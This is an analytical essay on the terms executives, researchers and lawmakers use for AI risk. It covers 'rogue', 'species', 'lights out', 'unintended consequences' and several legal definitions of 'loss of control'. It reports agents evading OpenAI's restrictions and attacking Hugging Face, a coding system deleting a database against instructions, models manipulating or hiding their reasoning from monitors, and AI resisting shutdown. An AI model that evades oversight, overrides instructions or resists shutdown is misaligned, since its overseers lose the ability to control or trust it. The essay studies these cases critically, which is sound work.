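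A takeover can also happen without a seizure of power. Hendrycks and colleagues list aggressive methods an AI could use, such as stealing money through cyberattacks, threatening people with biological weapons, and copying itself to poorly monitored data centers. They also describe people handing over more and more control to groups of AIs that begin to misbehave only years or decades later, when people may be unable to take control back. "Takeover" is a poor description of most of that process, and a listener who expects a coup might not recognize it, because people give the power away while the systems are still doing as they're told.

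### Suleyman's "digital species"

In a TED talk in April 2024, about a month after joining Microsoft, Mustafa Suleyman recalled his six-year-old nephew asking what an AI was. Suleyman found that his usual answers sounded defensive, so he proposed a new one: "AI should best be understood as something like a new digital species" (Suleyman, 2024). He immediately asked the audience not to take this too literally.

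His stated reason was safety. He argued that people can't control what they don't understand, so the words they use for AI matter. He had long called AI systems tools, but he considered tools to be "entirely subject to human control", and he no longer thought this was true of AI. The systems had memory and personality, he said, and could act by themselves "if we allow them". He thought that if people saw AI as a species, they would ask what the risks were and what boundaries to impose.

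Suleyman then used the metaphor again in a longer sentence, which Quartz quoted. To contain the "wave" of AI, keep people in charge of it and limit "the inevitable unintended consequences that are likely to arise", he said, "we should start to think about" AI systems much as people might think about "a new kind of digital species".

The five steps show that Suleyman makes surprisingly little use of the species metaphor in this sentence. He first describes AI as a wave, which has no aims. The consequences "arise" without anyone causing them, and he doesn't specify what they are or how bad they might be. "Unintended" means only that the developers won't have meant them, which is as true of lost jobs as of an AI that attacks people. The hedging is also odd, since something inevitable can't be merely likely. The species appears only at the end and does nothing. Only "we" are given something to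 do, which is to think about it in a certain way. Suleyman chose a metaphor of a living being to draw attention to the risks, but he described those risks in terms general enough to apply to a new tax.

By the end of the talk he had largely withdrawn the metaphor, saying that AI is a reflection of humanity and in that sense "it isn't a new species at all". In its description of the video, TED leaves this out, calls the metaphor "unignorable" and shortens it to "a new digital species", without "something like". Microsoft AI uses the same description on its *What is AI anyway?* page.

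Critics objected to what the metaphor suggests about AI and questioned whom it serves. Chris McKay, in *AI as a "New Digital Species"*, called it "overextended" because it evokes a self-determination that AI lacked and that Suleyman seemed reluctant to encourage. McKay also asked how people would feel about keeping another species under their control. The software company SAS (2024) published a reply by its vice president for applied AI, who feared that the metaphor would alienate people already apprehensive and invite "unwarranted fear or undeserved reverence". The reply also asked who benefits from the idea of a new species and who gets to be its steward. This is a fair question to put to a company that sells AI, but SAS sells AI too and had its own reasons to prefer calling it a tool. Axios' *AI optimists crowd out doubters at TED* (2024) found the conference's discussions of AI short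 on plans.

McKay supported his objection by claiming that AI systems "operate within a framework meticulously crafted by humans". The agents that got around OpenAI's restrictions in 2026 make that claim harder to defend. They support Suleyman's narrower claim that "tool" had become a misleading word, though they don't make AI a species.

In the questions after the talk, Chris Anderson, the head of TED, pointed out that a digital species could copy itself in nanoseconds, and asked whether a problem could happen within an hour. "No," Suleyman answered. "That is really not true." He said he knew of no evidence that anything like an "intelligence explosion" was near. He then admitted that "the species framing" had a weakness, since an AI, unlike an animal, would copy itself only if people gave it the ability.

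It is hard to tell how sure he was of this. He first said there was "no chance" that self-replication would emerge by accident, then in the next sentence gave it "a very low probability". He said it would happen if engineers deliberately designed it in, but added that it would also take a failure to "design them out". If engineers have to design an ability out, it might appear without anyone having put it in. His answer was still more informative than the prepared sentence, because he identified a specific danger and the people who could prevent it.

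Suleyman also told Anderson that autonomy was a threshold to approach with great care, and that people would not have to confront AI that improved itself without human oversight for "a good five to 10 years." OpenAI's chief scientist was urging people to confront it less than two and a half years later.

### Pachocki's "alien mind"

The scientist Jakub Pachocki published his essay *An Alien Mind* on September 6, 2026. He wrote that he strongly expected AI progress to continue at its current speed until AI systems increasingly drive their own development. The phrase "alien mind" appears only in the title, but a sentence near the end about keeping humans in control of the future uses "an alien intellect exceeding our own". The essay doesn't define "alien", but it makes three claims that explain the choice of word.

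Pachocki wrote that AI is "grown more than designed" because developers make it mainly by repeating a simple training step an enormous number of times. Engineers write the training procedure, but not the abilities and tendencies that result. Pachocki described OpenAI's large training runs as experiments whose results sometimes surprise the company.

Another is about how well people understand the result. Researchers can find small mechanisms inside a trained system, much as neuroscientists can in a brain, but its overall action "evades a description we can fully understand". OpenAI has relied mostly on reading the reasoning that its models write out before they answer, and Pachocki reported that this method was becoming less dependable. For example, models have got better at manipulating their own reasoning and at solving problems without writing any of it down.

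The last claim, and the one closest to the ordinary meaning of "alien", is that a mind with such a different origin may not follow human principles or extend them to new situations as a person would. Pachocki's example was the attack on Hugging Face, in which the agents kept to a rule against manipulating people but took other actions that went against the spirit of what OpenAI had taught them. That combination would seem very strange in a human attacker.

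None of this wording presents the AI as hostile. Pachocki wrote that an aligned AI should act with "love for humanity", and he hoped that such systems would develop new therapies. When he predicted harm, he switched to the language of action. In the essay's most direct warning, which its title does not convey, he wrote that some agents "will be pursuing their own objectives" and will bargain with people, trick them or blackmail them. He also called for defenses against "rogue agents".

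Three days later, the Chinese commentary *我们不能被硅谷“AI刹车论”吓住* (Huxiu, 2026; roughly, "Silicon Valley's talk of AI brakes must not scare us") attacked the word "grown" as a way of shifting responsibility. It argued that people choose the data, the objective and the training method, and that they control the switch. It added that a system can be hard to interpret and still be controllable, and it accused Pachocki of turning a gap in current science into a claim that AI is unknowable in principle.

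The last charge is unfair. Pachocki wrote that a good theory was unlikely soon without help from more powerful AI, and that the problems with monitoring were "not necessarily insurmountable". The complaint about responsibility is stronger, because "AI is grown" leaves out who grows it. Elsewhere in the essay, Pachocki did write of "our" training runs, meaning OpenAI's, but a reader who remembers one phrase from it will probably remember "AI is grown".

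Huxiu also treated the fear of one's own creation as a habit of Western storytelling. It offered a counterexample from the *Liezi*, an ancient Chinese text, in which the craftsman Yan Shi takes apart his lifelike puppet. The story suits a machine that people can understand by examining its parts, but Pachocki argued that researchers can examine the parts of an AI system and still be unable to predict its behavior.

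### A will, a shared identity and an animal's instincts

All four terms can lead a listener to believe more than the evidence supports. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of humanlike descriptions of AI, lists confusion about responsibility and moral status among the risks of unsupported descriptions. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell instead wanted metaphors that present AI as a computational exercise in simulating specific tasks, according to a commentary at NEPC, an education policy center. This is a useful correction for a chatbot that sounds sympathetic, but "simulating" would understate what agents did when they took real credentials from Hugging Face.

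"Rogue" and "takeover" suggest a will, since people who defy orders or seize power usually want something. The evidence supports only a weaker claim, that AI agents behave in goal-oriented ways. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on legal liability for AI agents, treats an agent as goal-oriented if it behaves in complex ways that tend to bring about a particular result. It uses "want" only "in a purely behaviorist sense", with no claim that the AI feels anything when it fails. An agent's "own" goal in this sense may be minor. Bengio includes subgoals that a system adopts while pursuing a goal people gave it, such as getting past a login page to finish a data collection task. Such goals are enough to make an agent dangerous, even if it has no wish to be free.

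"Species" suggests that all AI systems belong together and share interests, as does "AI takeover", which treats AI as a single character. It isn't even obvious how to count AI systems. A thousand copies of one model working on separate tasks could be one AI or a thousand, and a court might need to know which of them did the damage. The Hugging Face agents built their cooperation by exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week, according to Techdirt, and some still refused to join the attack. This shows that agents can form a group when they can communicate and have a common problem, but it isn't evidence that one company's systems would side with another's against people because both are AI.

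"Rogue" is misleading about groups in a different way. A rogue elephant is dangerous because it has left the herd, which implies that the herd is fine. A company that blames a rogue agent may therefore give the impression that only one agent was bad, but the attack on Hugging Face involved hundreds of agents.

People who hear AI called a "species" may also apply what they know about animals, including the idea that animals have interests of their own. According to Hendrycks and colleagues, Google co-founder Larry Page has called it "speciesist" for humans to keep control over AIs. Suleyman wanted the metaphor to help people contain AI, but it can just as easily make containment look like prejudice, as McKay's question suggested.

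The comparison with animals has some basis in theory. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that competition among AI systems could favor selfish traits, much as natural selection does. But an AI system doesn't inherit an animal's drive to stay alive. Bengio noted that evolution had to give animals a strong survival instinct, and he urged developers not to build one into AI. Even without that instinct, a system might resist being switched off because it couldn't then finish its task.

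## Terms that name a harm but no actor

"Rogue" and "species" draw attention to the AI itself. Other warnings describe a harm, sometimes to everyone alive, without stating its cause. Sam Altman made two well-known warnings of this kind in the first half of 2023, "lights out for all of us" and "it can go quite wrong", and he signed another about "the risk of extinction from AI". Executives borrowed a calmer phrase, "unintended consequences", from sociology.

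### "Lights out for all of us"

Altman made the remark at a venture capital event in San Francisco on January 12, 2023, according to Bove (2023), in *Sam Altman, the maker of ChatGPT, says the A.I. future is both…*. An audience member had asked for his best and worst cases for AI. *Transcript of Sam Altman's interview touching on AI safety*, posted on the forum LessWrong, gives his whole answer. Altman began with the best case, in which AI might discover more in a year than humanity has in its whole history, and bring "unbelievable abundance". The bad case, he said, "is like lights out for all of us".

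The question partly explains Altman's wording, because he was asked about outcomes. He described two without saying what would cause either. "Lights out" describes a harm that nobody escapes, but a listener can't tell whether a machine, a government or a laboratory accident would cause it.

His next sentence did include a cause. "I'm more worried about an accidental misuse case in the short term," he said, "where someone gets a super powerful". He broke off there to add that "it's not like the AI wakes up and decides to be evil", then returned to accidental misuse, which he called "super bad". He also said it was impossible to overstate the importance of "AI safety and alignment work".

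He was probably moving on to a different worry rather than explaining "lights out." "More worried" implies a comparison, probably with the case he had just described, and "in the short term" suggests that he expected that case later, if at all. Alignment work also tries to make a system's aims match what its developers intended, which would be an odd remedy if he were worried only about people with bad judgment. But he was speaking off the cuff and never finished the sentence that might have made his meaning clear.

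In the PC Gamer article *CEO of OpenAI says misuse of artificial intelligence could be 'lights out'*, Jimenez joined the two sentences, making misuse the cause of the catastrophe, and described alignment work as a way to prevent "abuse of the systems, intentional or otherwise". Its readers would have blamed careless or malicious users. Jimenez also complained that Altman had been as vague as possible, so the headline was more definite than the remark it reported. In Fortune, Bove quoted "lights-out" without the sentence about misuse, so readers could have blamed almost anything. Bove also quoted Altman as saying "the worst case", where the transcript has "the bad case".

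In Altman's account of the bad case, the AI does something only in the remark about evil, an idea he raised only to reject. Few people who worry about misaligned AI think a system has to be evil to be dangerous. It only has to pursue an aim that nobody intended, and Altman mentioned careless users and evil machines but not this possibility. He may still have been thinking in similar terms in October 2025, when the notes to Conversations with Tyler's *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence* described him as more worried about "accidental AI persuasion" than "intentional takeover".

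One commenter on the LessWrong transcript agreed with Altman that misuse would do more of the harm in the short term, but thought the short term might be very short. The commenter also gave an example that combines misuse and misalignment. If someone stole a model from OpenAI and ran it recklessly, the company could fairly call this misuse, even if the theft became a catastrophe only because the model was misaligned. "Accidental misuse" could cover a case like that, though Altman didn't say so.

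In spring 2023 an interviewer asked Altman what he had meant by "lights out". Hot Air's *AI: A brave new world ... or the end of it?* reposted the exchange. Altman said he expected a great future and understood why people would prefer to hear only about that, but he argued that talking about the downsides made a good result more likely. He said it would be wrong to pretend "there is not a pretty serious misuse case here". He compared AI with nuclear technology, saying its developers hadn't told the public to forget about "that bomb thing".

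This mostly explains why Altman had said it. As far as he explained "lights out", he meant misuse, and the comparison fits because a bomb has no aims and people decide where to drop it. That supports PC Gamer's headline after the fact. However, his February blog post had named both a misaligned system and an autocratic regime as possible causes of "grievous harm to the world". Most likely, "lights out" covered several causes from the start, and Altman talked about the one he found easiest to picture. In January he had said, "I can see the accidental misuse case clearly."

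"Lights out for all of us" is vague about the cause, but "everyone could die" would be just as vague. Plainer words existed, such as "extinction", which Altman endorsed in May. Still, "lights out" isn't a euphemism, because a person who hears it is unlikely to find it soothing.

### "It can go quite wrong"

Altman's best-known line from the Senate hearing on May 16, 2023 came at the end of a misunderstanding that he had several chances to correct. According to Tech Policy Press' *Transcript*, Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the hearing, read aloud Altman's earlier statement that superhuman machine intelligence is "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". Blumenthal then suggested that Altman might have been thinking of jobs, called that his own "biggest nightmare", and asked what Altman's was.

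Altman talked about jobs. He expected AI to eliminate some and create better ones, and he called GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, "a tool, not a creature". He didn't distinguish between losing jobs and the end of humanity. Christina Montgomery of IBM also talked about jobs. Gary Marcus, a professor testifying alongside them, then said he didn't think employment was Altman's worst fear, and that Altman "never told us what his worst fear actually is".

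Blumenthal invited Altman to respond. The official record, the U.S. Senate's *Senate Hearing 118-037*, shows him breaking off a sentence to widen its subject: "we, the field, the technology, the industry cause significant harm to the world". He said this could happen in "a lot of different ways" and added a moment later, "if this technology goes wrong, it can go quite wrong".

The first of these sentences actually names four actors. Altman deserves some credit for starting with "we", because few executives volunteer that their own industry might be the culprit. But the list mixes people with the technology they make, so a listener can't tell whether the technology does the harm or the industry does it by means of the technology. The more famous sentence leaves out the people. The technology "goes wrong", a phrase that suggests a malfunction more than a system competently pursuing the wrong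 aim.

Blumenthal thanked Altman and said he hoped the industry would help Congress to "target the harms and avoid unintended consequences". The exchange had begun a few minutes earlier with a question about the survival of humanity, but the senator's phrase could have applied to ordinary legislation, such as a farm subsidy. Altman had told him nothing that would have made it sound out of place.

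Reporters filled the gap in different ways. Fox News, in *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman discusses his ‘greatest fears’ for AI* (2023), took Altman's greatest fear to be "major harmful disruption for people". Zahn (2023), in *OpenAI CEO warns Senate*, described a technology that "falls into a downward spiral". Two weeks later, Roose (2023), in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*, ended a New York Times report about human extinction with the same quotation. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023) was the most accurate of the four. It added nothing of its own and reported that Altman, when pressed on his worst fear, "mostly avoided specifics".

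Of Altman's phrases, "quite wrong" comes closest to being a euphemism. In February he had warned more plainly of "grievous harm to the world" from a misaligned system, and Blumenthal had just read out an even stronger sentence. The question was about his worst fear, so he was probably answering about the same danger. But "quite wrong" is milder than either earlier statement, and many people saw it on its own, in a headline or a list of quotations.

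The case is weaker in the full answer. "Significant harm to the world" is only slightly softer than "grievous harm to the world", and nobody in the room could have thought he was describing something small. Later in the hearing, Senator Dick Durbin included "quite wrong" among the descriptions that were "hard to forget". The cause of the harm had disappeared since February, so the answer was mainly vague, and the shortened quotation made it look mild as well.

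### "The risk of extinction from AI"

On May 30, 2023, the Center for AI Safety published its statement, a single 22-word sentence that calls for making the risk of extinction from AI a global priority "alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war". The signatories listed on Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* include Altman, Amodei and Hassabis, all chief executives at the time. Mustafa Suleyman, who then ran Inflection AI and later joined Microsoft, also signed, as did Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott. Shin wrote that Elon Musk had signed too, but the center's page lists two co-founders of his company xAI and not Musk. Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) noted that no leaders from Meta had signed.

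"From" can introduce a cause without indicating whether anybody meant it to happen, since people die both from drowning and from gunshots. The comparisons to pandemics and nuclear war don't settle the matter either. A pandemic can spread without anyone wanting it to, as a misaligned AI might, whereas a nuclear war requires people to use weapons against one another, which is closer to misuse.

Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, told Roose that the organizers kept the statement short to unite experts who might disagree about the specific risks or how to prevent them. He had avoided listing 30 possible policies because that "dilutes the message". A commenter under the announcement, *Statement on AI Extinction*, also thought such a simple sentence made it easier to build a broad coalition.

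The method apparently worked. In March the Future of Life Institute, another nonprofit, had published a letter warning of "an out-of-control race" and calling for a six-month pause in training the largest models. It attracted more than 1,000 signatures, but Roose reported that not many came from the leading labs. The comparison is imperfect because the March letter asked those labs to stop their work, while the May statement asked nothing particular of them. Still, the May statement would probably have lost some signatories if it had specified misaligned AI or the companies racing to build it.

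Hendrycks was more specific when he spoke for himself. In the press release he said that "future AIs could pose a threat to human existence", with AIs as the subject, and he put malicious use in a separate list of immediate risks. The other signatories agreed only to the sentence, so his reading may not be theirs. Altman's signature shows that he took the risk of extinction seriously enough to say so in public, but not what he thought would cause it.

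The statement isn't a euphemism, because English has no harsher word for the outcome than "extinction". But it names no one who should do the mitigating, and "from AI" leaves out the companies that make it. Bove (2023), in *Sam Altman and other technologists warn*, reported critics' argument that chief executives were talking about extinction to distract from harms their products already caused, such as fake news. The statement can't confirm or refute that suspicion, and many of the people who signed it were academics, not executives. But the text OpenAI and Anthropic had signed doesn't specify what either company would do differently on May 31.

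### "Unintended consequences"

The phrase goes back to "The Unanticipated Consequences of Purposive Social Action", a 1936 essay by the sociologist Robert K. Merton. Tenner's *A World of Unintended Consequences* counts it among the most cited papers in sociology. Merton asked why people who act with a purpose so often get results they didn't expect. *Unintended by Design* (Parvin and Pollock, 2020) summarizes his three answers. People may not know enough, or they may make a mistake, such as assuming that what worked last time will work again. They may also want the immediate result so badly that they don't consider anything else, which Merton called "the imperious immediacy of interest".

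Merton's word was "unanticipated". Later writers, including Tenner in his title, replaced it with "unintended". Parvin and Pollock argue that the change matters because it hides the category of results that are unintended but fully expected. For example, a company that releases a powerful image generator doesn't intend anyone to forge photographs with it, but could hardly fail to expect that some people will. If people take "unintended" to mean that nobody could have known, the company escapes responsibility for something it foresaw.

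In the two researchers' main example, a scholar in a coffee shop tells a "smart cities" enthusiast that a central traffic system would enable mass surveillance and be vulnerable to hackers. "There are always unintended consequences," the enthusiast replies. The scene is a composite of conversations the researchers had over the years, so it illustrates a habit but doesn't show how common it is. They also observe that developers are quick to take credit for unintended results that turn out well.

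Technology executives have used the phrase about AI on at least these occasions.

| Date | Speaker and occasion | What the phrase covers |
|---|---|---|
| January 2023 | Satya Nadella, Davos | Unspecified effects of AI, which designers should consider together with the benefits |
| January 2024 | Satya Nadella, Davos | The drawbacks of "any new technology" |
| January 2024 | Satya Nadella, same appearance | Whatever regulation should "dampen" while it increases the benefits |
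| April 2024 | Mustafa Suleyman, TED talk | Whatever is likely to "arise" from the "wave" of AI |

Both men spoke for Microsoft, so the table can't show how common the phrase is in the industry. None of the four uses is about a particular harm, which shows how little a speaker commits to by using the phrase.

In the 2023 interview, published as a transcript in *Davos 23* (Tobin, 2024), World Economic Forum founder Klaus Schwab asked how AI could stay "human-centred". Nadella described an Indian farmer who had used a chatbot to apply for a government program in his own language. He said AI safety had to be a core consideration "right at the design time", and that both the benefits and the unintended consequences were "something that we harness". "Harness" is an odd word for unwanted consequences, but he was speaking live. Later in the interview he was specific about another danger, calling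 cybercrime the "unfortunate consequence" of spreading digital technology.

A year later Nadella urged companies to think about benefits and unintended consequences at the same time, instead of waiting for the consequences "to show up". *Microsoft’s CEO on AI and limiting ‘unintended consequences’* (Letzing, 2024) also quotes his view that the public would no longer accept products whose makers hadn't "thought through safety, trust, equity". Nadella was talking about results that a company can foresee without intending them, the category that Parvin and Pollock say gets lost. He used the phrase to argue for acting early, which is nearly the opposite of the shrug in the coffee shop, so their criticism of the phrase applies less to his use of it.

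With misaligned AI, the problem is that "unintended" always means unintended by somebody, and in these sentences that somebody is a person or a company with a plan. Merton wrote about purposive human action, and people still use the phrase to compare results with a human purpose. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the break-in was certainly an unintended consequence of OpenAI's test. But hundreds of agents had worked toward it for days, and "unintended consequence" describes their effort only as something that followed from the test. The phrase still refers to the company's purpose, which wasn't achieved, but leaves out the aim the agents were pursuing.

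The phrase "unintended consequences" also leaves out human wrongdoers. The World Economic Forum's *Satya Nadella*, a page for a video of his 2024 remarks, connects such consequences with misuse of AI, especially disinformation in an election year. The wording is the forum's, but it matches what many listeners would have had in mind. People who spread disinformation do so on purpose, so it is "unintended" only from the point of view of the company whose tool they used.

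Nadella also said that history's biggest lesson was not to be so much in awe of a technology "that we sort of feel that we cannot control it". This treats control as a matter of confidence, but being less in awe of a system won't help people who really can't control it.

Neither Nadella nor Suleyman can be shown to have used the phrase as a euphemism, because both spoke so vaguely. The phrase is mild, and plainer words exist for nearly everything it might cover. But the test for a euphemism also requires the speaker to have used the plainer word for the same thing, and Nadella's remarks are too general to identify what he meant. Scott, a senior Microsoft executive, accepted much stronger language when he signed the extinction statement, but that doesn't show that Nadella had extinction in mind at Davos. Suleyman is a stronger case, because he signed the statement himself, eleven months before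 his talk. Yet he called the unintended consequences "inevitable", and he can hardly have meant that extinction was inevitable, so he must have been describing a wider and mostly milder set of harms.

### When leaving out the actor is accurate

A sentence that names no actor is honest when the speaker doesn't know the cause, as is often the case with forecasts. If several routes lead to the same catastrophe, a warning that mentions only one overstates what the speaker knows and may lead governments to prepare for the wrong one. Altman's "a lot of different ways" was true. The extinction statement can be defended on the same grounds, since its signatories agreed about the size of the danger but disagreed about how it would come about. Company reports in the first hours after an incident deserve similar patience, because investigators who blame a model before reading its logs may later find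 that a hacker was responsible.

This defense is weaker than it seems, because a speaker who doesn't know which of several things will cause the harm can still list them. Altman had listed them in his February blog post, in a sentence shorter than his answer to Blumenthal. He could have repeated that sentence in May without claiming to know which cause was more likely.

The defense also fails when a listener has already assumed the wrong cause. Blumenthal told Altman explicitly that he took the threat to humanity's existence to be about jobs. After that, leaving the cause open wasn't neutral, because the senator's guess stood until someone corrected it. Marcus tried to. Altman may simply have been answering the question he was asked, as witnesses learn to do, but the effect on the hearing was the same.

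Speakers who don't know what will cause a harm can't use that uncertainty to defend the term "unintended consequences," because the term assumes that nobody, human or machine, will intend the harm, which they can't know. "Lights out" and "go quite wrong" leave that possibility open.

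## "Loss of control": one term, several definitions

"Loss of control" is harder to classify than "lights out" or "quite wrong" because, unlike those phrases, it implies that people are involved. They must have had control to lose it, and they end up worse off. The phrase does not mention AI, so the listener has to infer it.

Small changes in wording change the event being described. In "the AI takes control", the AI acts and gains the control people had. "We lose control" leaves the cause open, since the AI may have taken control or people may have been careless. "Control is lost" also omits who lost it. Writers often treat these phrases as equivalent. For example, *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026), a paper on planning for such emergencies, describes Alan Turing's 1951 prediction that machines would take control as his only mention of loss of control. The paper makes this claim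 in a footnote, which adds that Turing cited Samuel Butler's 1872 novel *Erewhon*, in which the machines never take control.

Translating in the other direction is riskier. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reframing AI Loss of Control* that people can lose control without any AI gaining it. They define control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them, and note that a farmer who can't cook will go hungry even after a great harvest. If thousands of automated purchasing programs reacted to one another and emptied a country's supermarkets, people would lose control of their food supply even though no program had taken control of it. Chin and colleagues conclude that AI far below superintelligence can cause such losses. That follows from their definition, but it uses the term much more broadly than executives usually do.

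Engineers also use the phrase without implying that a machine is resisting anyone. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) applies a safety engineering method in which "control has been lost" whenever a system with controls operates outside its safety limits, even if the cause is unknown. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of Apollo Research, found the phrase in the rules of several industries, where it can describe a car that swerves from the driver's path, an aircraft that leaves its flight path, or a missing radioactive source. Someone who knows the phrase from driving on ice may picture a skid when an executive means an AI system that resists being stopped.

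### What the definitions require

The *International AI Safety Report*, which Yoshua Bengio writes with a large group of experts, is probably the most widely cited source for a definition. In its 2026 edition, loss of control means that one or more general-purpose AI systems "operate outside of anyone's control" and that regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible". Stix and colleagues quote the previous edition as requiring "no clear path to regaining control", which they thought left it uncertain whether the term covered cases where recovery was possible but difficult and expensive. The 2026 definition covers such cases if recovery is extremely costly.

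A footnote to the 2026 definition limits the discussion to "active" loss of control, in which AI systems undermine oversight, and sets aside "passive" loss, in which people come to rely on AI too heavily. A reader who sees only the main definition could easily think that it covers both. The report still allows for cases of active loss in which a person designs or instructs a system to undermine control.

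*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* adopts this definition because it is narrow. The paper also separates cases where regaining control is "extremely costly" from those where it is "impossible". This distinction makes sense for emergency planners, who can still regain control in the costly case. The paper notes that even an irreversible loss would not always lead to extinction.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, uses a less demanding definition. Signing is voluntary, but companies that sign must always assess four risks, including loss of control, according to CSET, a policy research center at Georgetown University. The English text in Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* defines loss of control as the danger that people will no longer be able to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". This definition concerns what people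 can do and doesn't require the model to do anything. The code lists things the risk "may emerge from", including deception and "power-seeking behaviour", but they aren't part of the definition.

Stix and colleagues observe that, on this wording, loss of control arguably happens already. A user whose AI system cheats on a test can't reliably direct it. The owner of a production database couldn't reliably direct the AI coding system that wiped it after explicit instructions to change nothing. This reading relies on the sentence alone, but elsewhere the code reserves "systemic risk" for dangers with a significant impact on the EU market, which one cheating program wouldn't have. Under the code, difficulty of reversal contributes to a systemic risk but isn't essential to one.

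One of the two wordings in California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, appears in its definition of "catastrophic risk" (full text in *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), from AGORA, an archive of AI legislation). The definition includes a model "evading the control of its frontier developer or user", which describes escape as something the model does. Evasion counts only if a single incident contributes to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. Evasion that lasted only an hour could still qualify if it did that much harm.

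The other wording, "loss of control of a frontier model causing death or bodily injury", is in the list of "critical safety incidents" that developers must report to the state, normally within 15 days. The law doesn't define "loss of control". One injured person is enough, but a developer and a regulator could disagree about whether the injury resulted from a loss of control or an ordinary fault. The law's opening findings don't clarify the term much, because they group loss of control with hacking and biological attacks under "malicious uses and malfunctions". Loss of control presumably belongs with the malfunctions, though that word doesn't describe a model evading its developer well.

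Of the official definitions, the one in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) plainly includes handing over control. It covers people "passively ceding control" as well as AI systems that undermine control to pursue their own goals. In either case, there must be "no clear path to regaining control". The consensus, published in August, kept this condition although the international report had replaced it in February.

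| Definition | Must the AI act against people? | Must the loss be permanent? | Does gradual handing-over count? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | Yes, because of the footnote | No, "extremely costly" to reverse is enough | No |
| EU code of practice | No | No | Doubtful while people can still shut the model down |
| SB 53, "evading the control" | Yes | No | No, it takes a single incident |
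| SB 53, "loss of control" | Not stated | No | Hardly, it takes a death or injury |
| Singapore Consensus | No | Not strictly, but with no clear way back | Yes |

"Gradual" and "passive" loss of control are easy to confuse, but an AI system could actively undermine control over several years, and a government could hand over control in an afternoon. The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, expects loss of control to emerge slowly, and its *Q&A* (2026) borrows Hemingway's line about going bankrupt "gradually, and then suddenly". Yet the institute's definition concerns models that depart from their authorized limits until an operator can no longer prevent the results.

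A bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in 2025 has the broadest definition. As Stix and colleagues quote it, the definition covers a system that "operates beyond the scope intended" by its designers or operators. That is close to what "going rogue" means in the news. The agent that sent unsolicited emails after a failed search would count, unless a court applied the bill's closing words about harm to humanity to every behavior listed. The AI is the subject of every verb in the definition: it behaves, deviates, alters, pursues and subverts.

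Whether the attack on Hugging Face counts as loss of control depends on the definition. It fits most of the bill's list. It also fits the EU wording, since OpenAI plainly failed to direct its agents reliably, though it may not meet the code's requirement of a significant impact on the market. It falls short of SB 53's "catastrophic risk", because Amodei judged the economic damage minimal. It doesn't seem to meet the international report's definition either, as OpenAI regained control without extreme cost. Two executives using different definitions could therefore correctly give opposite answers about whether loss of control has ever happened.

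Stix and colleagues propose to fix this by dividing loss of control into three degrees. A "deviation" causes some harm but is fairly easy to contain, "bounded" loss of control causes great damage that people can still contain, and "strict" loss of control causes harm on the scale of extinction. They place the line between deviation and bounded loss of control at about $1.4 billion in economic damage, a figure adapted from a US government threshold for national emergencies. The Hugging Face attack would be a deviation.

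Their scale is useful for judging size, but its evidence is thin. The researchers reviewed 130 works and found 40 scenarios that met at least one of four official definitions. Only 12 were concrete enough to price. They present severity and persistence as separate measures but use the same dollar estimate for both, so their graph can't show a loss of control that is mild and permanent. They also leave out the gradual disempowerment of humanity because it is too uncertain to estimate.

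### Altman's three fears

On July 22, 2025, Sam Altman spoke at a Federal Reserve conference on capital rules for large banks. Rob Blackwell, of the financial company IntraFi, said that decades of science fiction had taught people that AI would "eventually kill us all", and asked what kept Altman up at night. Altman answered with "three sort of scary categories", according to the Federal Reserve's *Transcript of Integrated Review of the Capital Framework for Large Banks Conference* (2025).

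Altman began with misuse, saying that a "bad guy" might get superintelligence before the rest of the world had a version strong enough for defense, and use it to design a bioweapon, take down the power grid or steal everyone's money.

Altman then turned to what he said people "broadly called loss of control incidents". "That's kind of like the sci-fi movie," he said, without defining the term, and acted out an AI that doesn't want anyone to turn it off: "I'm afraid I can't do that." The line comes from HAL 9000, the ship's computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968). He was less worried about this than about misuse, but called it "a very grave concern if it came to pass".

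His remaining fear was that models might "kind of accidentally take over the world". In this scenario, people come to rely on systems that are smarter than they are and that they can't really understand, and society drifts in a strange direction "without a drop of malevolence from anyone". He mentioned young people who feel unable to make any decision without telling ChatGPT everything. In the longer term, he imagined a president who couldn't do better than follow the advice of "ChatGPT-7", and said that he himself might hand OpenAI over to it. Each such decision might be right on its own, he said, but together they would transfer a large part of society's decision-making to the AI.

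Altman used "loss of control" for a scenario in which a machine defies people, although the phrase doesn't mention AI. He used "take over", which makes the models the actors, for a future in which people hand their decisions to the models and the models do as they're asked. Someone who heard only the labels would probably match each one to the wrong scenario.

| Definition | An adversary misuses superintelligence | An AI refuses to be turned off | People come to depend on AI |
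|---|---|---|---|
| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | No, somebody still controls it | Only if stopping it is extremely costly or impossible | No |
| EU code of practice | No, it lists weapons and cyberattacks separately | Yes, if the risk is large enough | Doubtful |
| SB 53, "evading the control" | No, though another clause covers help with weapons | Only if mass harm follows from a single incident | No |
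| Singapore Consensus | No | Only if there is no clear way back | Yes, on the same condition |

None of these definitions counts misuse as loss of control, so Altman's distinction between the two matches official usage. His film scene fits some of the definitions better than others. HAL kills four of the five people on board before the survivor disconnects it. Under the EU wording this is a loss of control, since the crew couldn't reliably direct the computer or shut it down. Under SB 53, four deaths are far too few for a "catastrophic risk", but HAL's maker would have to report the incident. Whether the scene meets the international report's definition depends on whether four deaths make regaining control "extremely costly".

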